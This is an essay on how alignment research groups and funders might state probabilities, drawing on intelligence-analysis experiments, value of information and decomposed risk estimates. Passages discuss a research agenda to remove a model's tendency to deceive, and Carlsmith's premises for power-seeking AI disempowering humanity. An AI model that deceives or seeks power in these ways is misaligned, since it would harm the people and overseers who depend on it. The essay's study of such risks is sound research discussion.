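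The probability, the disagreement and the prospect of change all had statistically significant effects on support for acting. The effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The prospect of change had twice as large an effect on whether people wanted to gather more information before deciding as on any other answer. The table shows average agreement with waiting, on a seven-point scale.

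| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among the analysts had almost no effect on support for waiting if the estimate could change, but raised it from 4.31 to 5.01 if the estimate was unlikely to change. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, but it is hard to see why when the analysts expected to learn little by waiting and the rebels might move the hostages. Perhaps the participants thought that analysts who disagreed so much still had something to learn. Funders may be similarly tempted to ask for another round of reviews whenever reviewers disagree, even if none of the reviewers expects to learn anything new.

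Answers to short written scenarios don't show how large these effects would be in a real crisis. The experiment also described each property in plain words, so it doesn't show how officials would have interpreted "low confidence".

Another study suggests that people without special training can tell the three properties apart. About 1,000 online respondents made political forecasts and rated each forecast on all three properties, using five-point scales. The three ratings were identical only 17% of the time and differed by at least three points in a quarter of cases. For example, respondents thought their forecasts of whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election rested on unusually good evidence and were unlikely to change, but that reasonable people could disagree about them. Alignment researchers could presumably make the same distinctions about their own agendas, though their ratings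 wouldn't necessarily be accurate.

### Two "low confidence" findings in 2025

In January 2025, the CIA said it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was "more likely than a natural origin" (Edwards, 2025, *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, But Confidence Remains Low*). ODNI forbids analysts from mixing confidence and likelihood this way in their reports, although this was a spokesperson's statement. The agency added that both origins remained plausible. The finding didn't result from any new intelligence, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*.

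Some people nevertheless treated a laboratory origin as established. Science Feedback criticised a Daily Mail headline that had the CIA saying "Covid DID come from Chinese lab". The White House press secretary called a lab leak "the confirmable truth" in late January, and in May the president's budget request stated that several intelligence agencies had confirmed it. *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025) points out that the agencies that favoured a lab leak had only low or moderate confidence in that judgement, and that as many as five others leaned towards a natural origin or were undecided.

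In June 2025, American aircraft and missiles struck three nuclear sites in Iran. An early Defense Intelligence Agency report found that the attack might have delayed the country's nuclear programme by only a few months. The agency called the report "a preliminary, low confidence assessment", according to Nextgov's *US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025). Officials used that label to dismiss the finding. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) describes how the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cited the label while condemning the leak, and how President Trump kept insisting that the strikes had "totally obliterated" the programme. But the weakness of the evidence for limited damage did not support Trump's claim.

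Officials of the same administration thus read "low confidence" as compatible with certainty about the Covid finding and as a reason to disbelieve the Iran report. They had political reasons to prefer these conclusions, so a clearer label might not have changed what they said. But it would have helped other readers see whether better information was likely to come soon. The Iran report relied on what was known a day and a half after the attack, and the agency expected to refine it as more intelligence came in. Fortune (2025) reported that intelligence officials thought the Covid question might never be resolved. A reader who could wait a few weeks should therefore have waited for better information about Iran, but had little reason to wait on Covid.

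### Two agendas with a 10% chance

Funders face the same choice between deciding now and paying to learn more. Suppose a funder is considering two agendas, each with a 10% chance of success. The supervision agenda is about how people could check the work of AI systems much more capable than today's. Its success depends on what those systems turn out to be like, and nothing anyone could learn this year would change the estimate. The editing agenda aims to remove a model's tendency to deceive by altering its activations. A cheap pilot would test whether the alteration survives further training. It has a 20% chance of surviving, which would raise the estimate to 40%. If it doesn't survive, the estimate would fall to 2.5%.

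These figures are consistent with the original 10%:

(20% × 40%) + (80% × 2.5%) = 8% + 2% = 10%

The estimates a group might hold after a pilot, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to its current estimate. If the group expected the pilot to raise its estimate on average, it would already have a reason to raise it. For example, imagine 1,000 agendas, of which 100 would succeed. Suppose 80 of those 100 pass the pilot, and so do 120 of the 900 that would fail. Of the 200 that pass, 80 would succeed, so passing raises the estimate from 10% to 40%. Of the 800 that don't pass, 20 would succeed, so not passing lowers it to 2.5%.

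The funder pays for an agenda in full only if it has at least a 15% chance of success. This threshold would make sense if a full grant cost $1.5 million and she valued success at $10 million, because 15% of $10 million is $1.5 million. Neither agenda reaches the threshold, and with these figures, funding either one now would lose her $500,000 on average.

The pilot lets her decide on the full grant after seeing the result. If the estimate rises to 40%, the grant is worth $4 million to her and costs $1.5 million, a gain of $2.5 million. If the estimate falls, she declines and gains nothing. A 20% chance of gaining $2.5 million is worth $500,000, which is the most she should pay for the pilot. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information. If the pilot costs $100,000, she gains $400,000 on average. For the supervision agenda, the value of any study this year is zero.

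A pilot may not be worth paying for even when the estimate is responsive. If the result could only move the estimate for the editing agenda to 6% or 14%, the funder would decline the full grant either way. Delay can also reduce the pilot's value. If waiting for the pilot halved the value of success to $5 million, the full grant would gain her only $500,000 after a good result, and the pilot would be worth $100,000, exactly what it costs.

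"Low confidence" would not have helped her choose, because it could describe both agendas. Nor would a range. Experts might put either agenda anywhere from 2.5% to 40%, but only for the editing agenda can anyone find out this year which end is nearer the truth. For her to see the difference, each report has to contain the current estimate and the exact claim it refers to. It also has to say what the group could learn before the next funding decision, how much that would cost and how long it would take, how likely each result is, and what the estimate would be after each one. The editing group could fit this into a few sentences:

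"We give this method a 10% chance of working on the leading models by 2029. A three-month pilot costing $100,000 would test whether the edit survives further training. We think the edit has a 20% chance of surviving, which would raise our estimate to 40%. Otherwise, our estimate would fall to 2.5%."

The supervision group would need only to give its 10% and say that it expects to learn nothing this year that would change it.

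A group that wants money for a pilot has a reason to exaggerate how much the pilot could change its mind. But it has now committed in writing to lowering its estimate to 2.5% if the edit doesn't survive. If that happens and the group still says 10%, the funder can ask why.

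## Do people decide better with numbers than with words?

A funder who reads "10%" instead of "a small chance" has a better idea of what the group means, but she won't necessarily make a better decision. The Bay of Pigs invasion is a famous reason to think that numbers improve decisions. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1961 to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves, the chiefs put the probability of success at about 30%. They told Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean good odds. General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected people to read it as "not too good".

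We can't know whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30%". But psychologists have often had people make the same kind of decision from words and from numbers, and in most of these experiments people decided about equally well with either.

### Bets made from words and from numbers

Budescu and Wallsten review several of these experiments, including two of their own. In the first, from 1988, they and Weinberg asked each participant for the best word and the best number to describe each of 11 spinners. Participants then used these descriptions to bid for lotteries or rate their attractiveness. They won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numbers than with words, but their bids and ratings were almost identical in both cases.

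Those participants were reading their own words, so they were unlikely to misunderstand them. In the 1990 version, bidders had only another person's description of the spinner. They took the words to mean chances closer to 50% than intended, as people usually do, but their average bids and expected gains were the same as with numbers.

In Erev and Cohen (1990), four basketball experts gave forecasts in words and in numbers for 27 real events, such as one player outscoring another. The researchers disguised the events, and 36 students ranked bets on them using only the forecasts. The students did much better than chance, and equally well with either format. Budescu and Wallsten found one exception, an experiment in which estimates based on words were less accurate when there were four possible outcomes instead of two.

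These results are surprising, given how much people disagree about what the words mean. Misreadings in opposite directions cancel out on average, which partly explains the results. In the 1990 experiment, the typical spread of the bids was about 1.6 times as large with words as with numbers (2.44 times the variance). This extra spread matters little over a long series of small bets, but a grant applicant usually gets only one decision.

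The equal averages can also hide a systematic difference. In a 1994 experiment by González-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten, people ranked gambles mostly by prize when the probabilities were in words, and mostly by probability when they were in numbers. Either habit can help. A 20% chance of $50 is worth more on average than a 60% chance of $15 ($10 against $9), so attending to the prize helps. If the $50 prize falls to $40, that gamble is worth only $8, and attending to the probability helps. The researchers designed half of the sets of gambles to favour ranking by prize and half to favour ranking by probability, and average profits came out equal.

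Nearly all alignment funding applications aim at an enormous benefit, so a funder who gives more weight to the size of the benefit when its probability is vague will tend to overrate the agendas least likely to succeed.

### Giving words and wanting numbers

Most people would rather give a probability in words and receive one in numbers, which psychologists call the preference paradox. In a study by Erev and Cohen, three of the four experts used words for almost every prediction when they had a choice. Of the 36 students who had to bet on the predictions, 27 always chose to see numbers. When 21 of these students then made forecasts for other people, 14 used words.

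Doctors and patients show a similar pattern. In a study by Brun and Teigen, 50 of 66 doctors preferred to give probabilities in words, while 38 of 64 patients preferred to receive numbers. In a survey of 442 students, 35% preferred to give words and receive numbers, and almost nobody preferred the reverse. People said that words were easier and more natural to give, while numbers were more precise. Ruth Beyth-Marom suggested that forecasters may also prefer words because forecasts made in words are hard to check.

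Vagueness can help a group, however. Erev, Wallsten and Neal had a forecaster describe a three-part spinner to three people, who each bet privately on one of the parts. Forecasters increasingly used words rather than numbers when the whole group earned more if its members bet on different parts, but not when it earned more if they bet on the same part. Vague agendas might similarly lead funders to back different approaches to alignment. But funders who want variety can agree to divide the work between them, and they would do this better if they knew the probabilities.

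### Officials reading numbers

The usual objection to numbers is false precision. A reader who sees "65%" may assume a rigorous calculation behind it and act too readily. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers. The officials read about proposed operations and rated how strongly they supported acting and waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

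One scenario was a raid to free three hostages in Syria. Half of the officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a particular compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. The other half read 65% and 80% instead of those words. Everyone also read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and rested on incomplete information.

Among the 199 officials who saw only this scenario, those given numbers supported the raid less than those given words (an average of 4.52, compared with 5.33) and supported waiting more (4.11, compared with 3.14). If false precision were a serious problem, the numbers should have made officials keener to act or less interested in waiting.

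The result was much weaker among the other 208 officials, who also read about a drone strike and about aid to local security forces. Their support for action fell by an average of 0.10 when they were given numbers, which could easily be chance. The fall was clear only for the middle version of the hostage scenario, which the 199 had also read. Among 1,458 members of the public, the average fall was larger, at 0.45, and more consistent. So there is good evidence that numbers don't make people rash, but weaker evidence that they make officials more cautious in general.

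Perhaps numbers make it easier to see how the risks combine. The chance of finding the hostages and getting them out was 65% × 80%, or 52%. An official who reads "likely" and "very likely" may not notice that the raid would fail about half the time. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they say people may just be biased against acting on numerical judgements. If the explanation is correct, it should also apply to a theory of change, where each step can sound likely even if the whole chain is not.

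The experiment shows that the format changes decisions, but not that numbers improve them, because the scenarios had no right answer and more caution isn't always better. Everyone also read a warning about the analysts' judgements, so the experiment can't show how officials would treat a percentage without such a warning.

### Officials producing numbers

In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser had the 208 officials judge probabilities themselves on 35 questions, most of them factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half the officials answered in percentages, and half chose from seven terms ranging from "remote" to "almost certainly".

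To score the two groups fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into seven bands that matched the terms. They scored every answer in a band as the average percentage people had given in that band for that question. Writing 97% instead of 93% therefore couldn't worsen a person's score, but choosing the extreme bands too often could. People who used numbers did choose them too often. Their answers were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for words, and their Brier scores were 14% worse.

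The researchers think anchoring may explain the difference. Someone who is fairly sure of a statement may start from 100% and come down only to 95%, whereas "very likely" easily expresses the same doubt and covers much lower probabilities. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the difference. Without the worst quarter of them, it fell to 5%, and it was not significant in the better half of the sample.

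Part of the gap may come from how the researchers interpreted the words. If someone uses "remote" only for chances below 5%, they will pick "very unlikely" for a 10% chance and look more cautious than they are. When the researchers tried two other sets of meanings for the words, the gap fell to 6% with one and 8% with the other.

An earlier experiment had a different result. In *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments* (1993), Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick had 21 people judge 600 statements about geography, demography and history, once in words and once in numbers. Accuracy was virtually identical, but people were more overconfident when they used words. They chose most of the words themselves, so the advantage of words in 2017 may have depended on the seven-term scale used there. Writing a number seems unlikely to make a careful person overconfident,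 though it probably makes overconfidence easier for a careless person.

### What rounding loses

Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities contain any information. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

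The researchers calculated the Brier score of the original forecasts. They then divided the probability scale into bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated the score again. With three equal bins, for example, a forecast of 95% becomes 83.3%. If such events happen 95% of the time, this raises the expected Brier score from 0.048 to 0.061, which is 29% worse. But if they happen only 75% of the time, rounding improves the score from 0.228 to 0.194, because it removes some of the overconfidence. The test could therefore have shown that vaguer forecasts score better.

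The table shows how much worse the forecasts became on average. Seven bins correspond to the American Directive 203 scale. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, when analysts use these terms to mean probability. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we believe", which mean only that something is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three bins | Two bins |
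|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The losses for superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, look very large partly because their original scores were so low. If a score on one question rises from 0.01 to 0.03, that is a 200% loss, although the forecast is still excellent. Their median loss with three bins was 55%. Still, vague language loses the most information when the best forecasters use it.

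The 0.7% is a fair argument for official vocabularies, because it means that seven well-chosen terms preserve nearly everything ordinary forecasters know. But the calculation assumes that every reader converts "likely" to exactly the middle of its official range, and real readers are much less accurate. The 0.7% covers only what is lost when the writer chooses a word, and misreading adds to that loss.

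Skill, practice and about an hour of training all affected how much precision was useful. Education and numeracy made almost no difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill, so being bad at maths is not a good reason to avoid percentages. People in teams also made finer distinctions that proved accurate. Anchoring may even have helped them, because a team member could start from a colleague's estimate and adjust it.

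The results were similar for longer and shorter forecasts. The researchers set aside the easiest ones, which were nearly certain and were made within two weeks of a question's closing date, and divided the rest into three equal groups by time horizon. Rounding generally reduced accuracy in all three groups. But the average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed, and the researchers say the data can't show whether precision is useful over several years.

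### Overconfident officials and underconfident analysts

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gave similar surveys to 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true slightly less than 60% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores.

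Officials who answered in words were also overconfident. The statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. The officials were also too inclined to believe whatever statement they were asked about. When half of them judged one statement and half judged its opposite, the two average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%. A group that asks its members how likely their method is to work should therefore ask some of them how likely it is to fail.

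Friedman then tried a very short form of training. Before starting, 689 officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been badly overconfident and looking at a graph of the results. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't get the training, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. This is impressive for two minutes, but the trained officials would still have done better by answering 50% every time.

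Professional analysts can do far better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian unit where Barnes had introduced numbers out of ten. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for always giving the overall frequency of the events.

These analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found that they could make the forecasts more accurate by pushing them outwards, for example by turning 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%. This reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. (Turning 90% into 100% seems unwise for any single forecast, even if it improves the average.)

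Mandel and Barnes had no comparison group that used only words, so their results don't show that numbers made the analysts accurate. In their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words were also well calibrated and underconfident. How the analysts worked probably explains their accuracy better. They were specialists who wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager, whereas Friedman's officials answered a quick survey on many subjects. But without numbers, Mandel and Barnes couldn't have measured the underconfidence or corrected it so easily.

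Giving everybody the same warning could therefore do harm. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* describes the objection that warning all analysts about overconfidence may just make them underconfident, and their reports less informative to decision-makers. Friedman's two minutes of training would probably have made the Canadian analysts worse. An alignment group should check its own record before deciding whether to raise or lower its stated confidence.

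### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some experts avoid giving a range because they fear that readers will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). They added statements of uncertainty, either in words or as numerical ranges, to texts about subjects including climate change and immigration. Numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust, and people's prior beliefs about the subject didn't change how they responded to the uncertainty.

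The larger experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) used Covid-19 statistics and had 10,519 participants. A numerical range may have made people trust the figure slightly less, but it didn't affect their trust in the source. Individual reactions vary more than these averages suggest. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants in several earlier studies saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

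These experiments were mostly about present facts, and the sources weren't asking readers for money. Trust in a forecaster also depends on whether the forecast turns out to be right. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that forecasters who gave an event a low probability were more credible with numbers than with words when the forecast turned out wrong, but less credible when it turned out right. The format made no difference for high probabilities.

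The researchers think the reason is that words imply recommendations. In their second experiment, words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. Telling a funder that an agenda is "unlikely to work" therefore sounds like advice not to fund it, while giving it a 10% chance leaves the decision to the funder.

### Research with no early outcome

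The findings about readers should apply to alignment fairly well, because a funder reading an application, like an official deciding on a raid, doesn't know how things will turn out. Misreadings, and the tendency to focus on the possible benefit when the probability is vague, don't depend on when the outcome becomes known.

The findings about accuracy are harder to extend. The tournament's organisers wrote every question so that they could judge the answer clearly. The Canadian forecasts covered up to about a year ahead, yet about a fifth of those with numbers were too vague to score as simply right or wrong. The detector group would have to wait until the end of 2028 to score even its technical claim. Meanwhile, it could practise on smaller claims that it can score within months, such as whether the next version of the probe will beat the current one. A good record on these would be evidence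 about its technical forecasts, but weak evidence about its judgement of catastrophic risk.

Clinical researchers may be a better guide to how alignment groups would forecast their own work. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the people running trials gave their main result an average 59.6% chance of being positive, but only 43.3% of the results were. They put the chance of finishing on time at 72.2%, but only 13.4% did. Their average Brier score for the main result was 0.25, no better than answering 50% each time. They were still moderately good at telling which trials would succeed, so a funder could have learned something from their forecasts after lowering them.

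The rounding test is also not very informative about the very small probabilities that matter most in alignment, because rounding them barely changes the Brier score. Suppose two agendas each cost $2 million, and one has a 4% chance of success and the other 1%. Both fall in Directive 203's "almost no chance" range, which has a midpoint of 3%. Rounding them to 3% adds less than 0.001 to either expected Brier score. But if the funder values success at $100 million, the first agenda is worth $4 million to her and the second only $1 million. After rounding, both look worth $3 million, so she funds both and loses an expected $1 million on the second.

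This supports precision only if somebody can tell a 4% chance from a 1% chance. Superforecasters could apparently make useful distinctions near the ends of the scale. When Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded all of the superforecasters' forecasts below about 15% to a single value, scores on those forecasts became 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding made scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly improved the median. The questions were also about events only a few months away, and forecasters could follow news reports and compare past cases.

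## Can a research agenda's effect on risk be given a number?

A funder can put a number on the detector agenda's effect on risk, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. One way to get it is to split the question into four parts and multiply:

expected cut in risk = chance the method works × chance developers adopt it × chance nobody else would have supplied it in time × cut in risk if all of this holds

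Suppose the funder thinks the probe has a 30% chance of working on systems that could cause a catastrophe. (The group leader's 75% was only for passing a test by the end of 2028.) The funder also thinks there is a 50% chance that the probe will be adopted, and a 40% chance that nobody else would have supplied anything as good. If all three are true, she expects the probe to reduce the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points.

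30% × 50% × 40% × 2 points = 0.12 points

The 0.12 is an average of two outcomes. She thinks there is a 6% chance that the agenda cuts the risk by 2 points and a 94% chance that it makes no difference. The group's leader gave only a 2% chance of a cut of one point or more, and the two of them can find out where they disagree by comparing their factors.

She has to estimate each chance assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Developers are more likely to adopt a probe that works, so the 50% should be higher than her estimate for probes in general. The 40% should perhaps be lower than her first guess, because other teams are more likely to have also found a method that works.

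The formula also omits harm. If there is a 5% chance that the probe gives developers a false sense of security and raises the risk by 2 points, she should subtract 0.10 points, which leaves 0.02.

Her four inputs are guesses, so she should also try a range for each.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method works | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Developers adopt it | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Nobody else would have supplied it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
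| Cut in risk | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
| Expected cut | 0.006 points | 0.12 points | 0.84 points |

The highest result is 140 times the lowest, but either result requires her to be wrong in the same direction on all four factors. Suppose each factor is independently equally likely to be at the low or high end of its range. Of the 16 combinations, one gives 0.006 points and one gives 0.84. The average is 0.15 points, but 11 of the 16 results fall below it, and the median is about 0.07. The highest result makes up 35% of the sum of all 16.

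Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when uncertain factors span several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk of an AI catastrophe is more likely than not below 3%. A median like this describes a typical case better than the mean does, but a funder who makes many grants should still decide by the mean, because a few large successes may account for most of what her money achieves.

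### Three likely steps

Suppose the group writes that the probe is likely to work, that developers are then likely to adopt it, and that it is then likely to catch a dangerous system in time. If "likely" means 55 to 80%, as in Directive 203, the chance that all three happen is between 17% and 51%. That range runs from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance" on the directive's scale, so the group can't call the combined outcome "likely".

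Calling each step of an argument "very likely" still leaves its overall probability unclear. If "very likely" means 80 to 95%, multiplying the probabilities of four such steps gives between 41% and 81%, which could be "unlikely" or "very likely". Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk has the same problem because it describes its factors in words.

### Published estimates

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, proposed modelling what extra resources for AI safety would achieve. The model would allow for diminishing returns and for uncertainty about when AI reaches human level. Direct work on safety is preferable if human-level AI arrives soon, while theory and building the field matter more if it is far off. According to the proposal, estimating the inputs would be a major part of the work.

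Some people express such estimates in microdooms, each a one in a million chance of existential catastrophe. The funder's 0.12 percentage points is 1,200 microdooms. Two people can agree on what a much larger field would achieve and still disagree about how much the next researcher would help. Suppose growth from 350 researchers to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points. The next researcher would then avert about 10 microdooms if each new researcher helps equally, or about 85 if each doubling of the field helps equally.

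Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used the second kind of assumption. He was a first-year university student choosing a career, and he wanted a sceptical estimate. He assumed that each doubling of all the safety research done so far cuts the risk by 5% of its current level, and that he had a 30% chance of doing work nobody else would have done. He estimated that a new researcher does as much good as somebody who gives about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended global health charities.

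The 5% came from a comment on an internet forum, and the 30% was his own judgement. He says the whole field might cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3, depending almost entirely on the effect of each doubling. But he had put the total risk at 0.75%, so it couldn't fall by 3 points.

The 0.75% was also a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, or 33 times as high. A member of the group pointed this out about six weeks after he published, and he added a correction. Several readers had already praised the analysis. They may not have checked that input, and 0.75% doesn't look obviously wrong to someone without a firm estimate of their own.

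Two other commenters thought the effect might not be positive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the hard part is avoiding work that does harm, for example by encouraging false hope. Michael Dickens thought that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Hazem suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that each doubling cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%, which gives an average cut of 8%. If harm and benefit were equally likely, the average would be zero.

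*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) has a much more detailed model, though of computing power rather than any particular agenda. In the model, a company starts with 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

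These cuts of 24 and 11 points come from nearly the same proportional reduction in danger. The model adds up the danger from month to month, and halving that total replaces the chance of survival with its square root. A 25% chance of survival would rise to 50%, and a 75% chance to about 87%, close to Gan's results. An agenda that claims to cut the risk by "2 points" should therefore also state its estimate of the risk before that cut.

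Gan calls the results a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk, not an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A press release that said "safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 51%" would be misleading, because the model is built on an assumption about how quickly safety research reduces danger.

Economists can say more about what a cut in risk would be worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value people place on their own lives, which implies they would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending is. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact right amount, but that it was far more than anyone spends now. This may well be true of the field as a whole, but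 it doesn't help a funder choose between two agendas unless she knows how effective each one is.

### Does splitting a claim bias the answer?

The best-known estimate of this kind covers the risk itself, not how much research could reduce it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. Nate Soares of MIRI replied with his own rough figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

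| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
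| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on his exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regarded his 5% estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. By May 2022, his estimate had risen to over 10%.

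Soares objected mainly that the method tends to give answers that are much too low. People like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they choose probabilities near 50% for each step. Multiplying six steps at 50% gives 1.6%, while multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a 2016 post by Jeff Kaufman, quotes his account of three errors. People don't update enough when they imagine that earlier steps have succeeded, they forget other routes to the same outcome, and they give middling probabilities to everything. One of Yudkowsky's examples was Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver should have been much more confident about the last two stages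 in the case where Trump had survived the first four.

Soares's own numbers show a smaller version of the effect. He got 77% when he split the claim into three steps and 69% when he split it into six, though his opinion of AI had presumably not changed.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-step version, which also came to about 5%, but this was a weak test because he had made his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also rewrote the argument as a case that humanity will be fine, in which the failure of any one premise would prevent the catastrophe. Soares objected that this only restates a 5% chance of catastrophe as a 95% chance of avoiding it. He offered a different chain, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent about it. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75%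 and 60%, which he said were not his real estimates, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

Carlsmith answered this well. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if every step is necessary, and humanity might survive without all three conditions, for instance if AI arrives in 15 years but alignment turns out to be easy. He thinks some claims do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark eats them, and that the skill lies in splitting a claim into its natural parts. But he accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, since things have already gone badly wrong in a world where AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage.

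Kaufman defends splitting an estimate into steps because it makes people think through each one and helps them avoid the usual overoptimism about plans. Businesses do this when they estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something. He thinks this works much better for them than guessing the total, but they can also check their estimates against sales.

Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, has continued the dispute by criticising a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog for using a five-stage calculation to estimate a 2.6% risk of extinction from misalignment. Harms points out that cautious-looking numbers can also exaggerate a risk. For example, someone might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year because that seems modest, but this implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century.

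One of the blogger's stages is a 70% chance that researchers find a better way to align AI if ordinary training fails. This implies an estimate of what alignment research is worth. His stages multiply to:

90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% ≈ 2.6%

The second 30% is the chance that alignment research fails. If failure were certain and nothing else changed, the total would be 8.6%. By his figures, the research therefore cuts the risk by 6 percentage points. Very few people have published numbers that allow this calculation, and he doesn't seem to have intended his for that purpose.

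Splitting an estimate into more steps tends to make the result too low, which understates the danger in an estimate of risk and the benefit in an estimate of an agenda's effect. Suppose a sceptical reviewer splits the funder's 50% for adoption into five steps: a developer hears of the probe, tests it, approves it, installs it and keeps it running. If he gives each step 80%, adoption falls to 33%. To stay at 50%, the steps would have to average about 87%. The funder should estimate adoption both as a single number and step by step, and if the answers differ, she should decide which she believes before using either.

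She should also count indirect effects, such as other researchers using the group's test set. If that adds 0.03 points on average, the total rises from 0.12 to 0.15.

### The case against such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates like Carlsmith's are little more than guesses. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good forecasting record, but they say none of these is available for existential risk from AI.

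An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who are the reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones and use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

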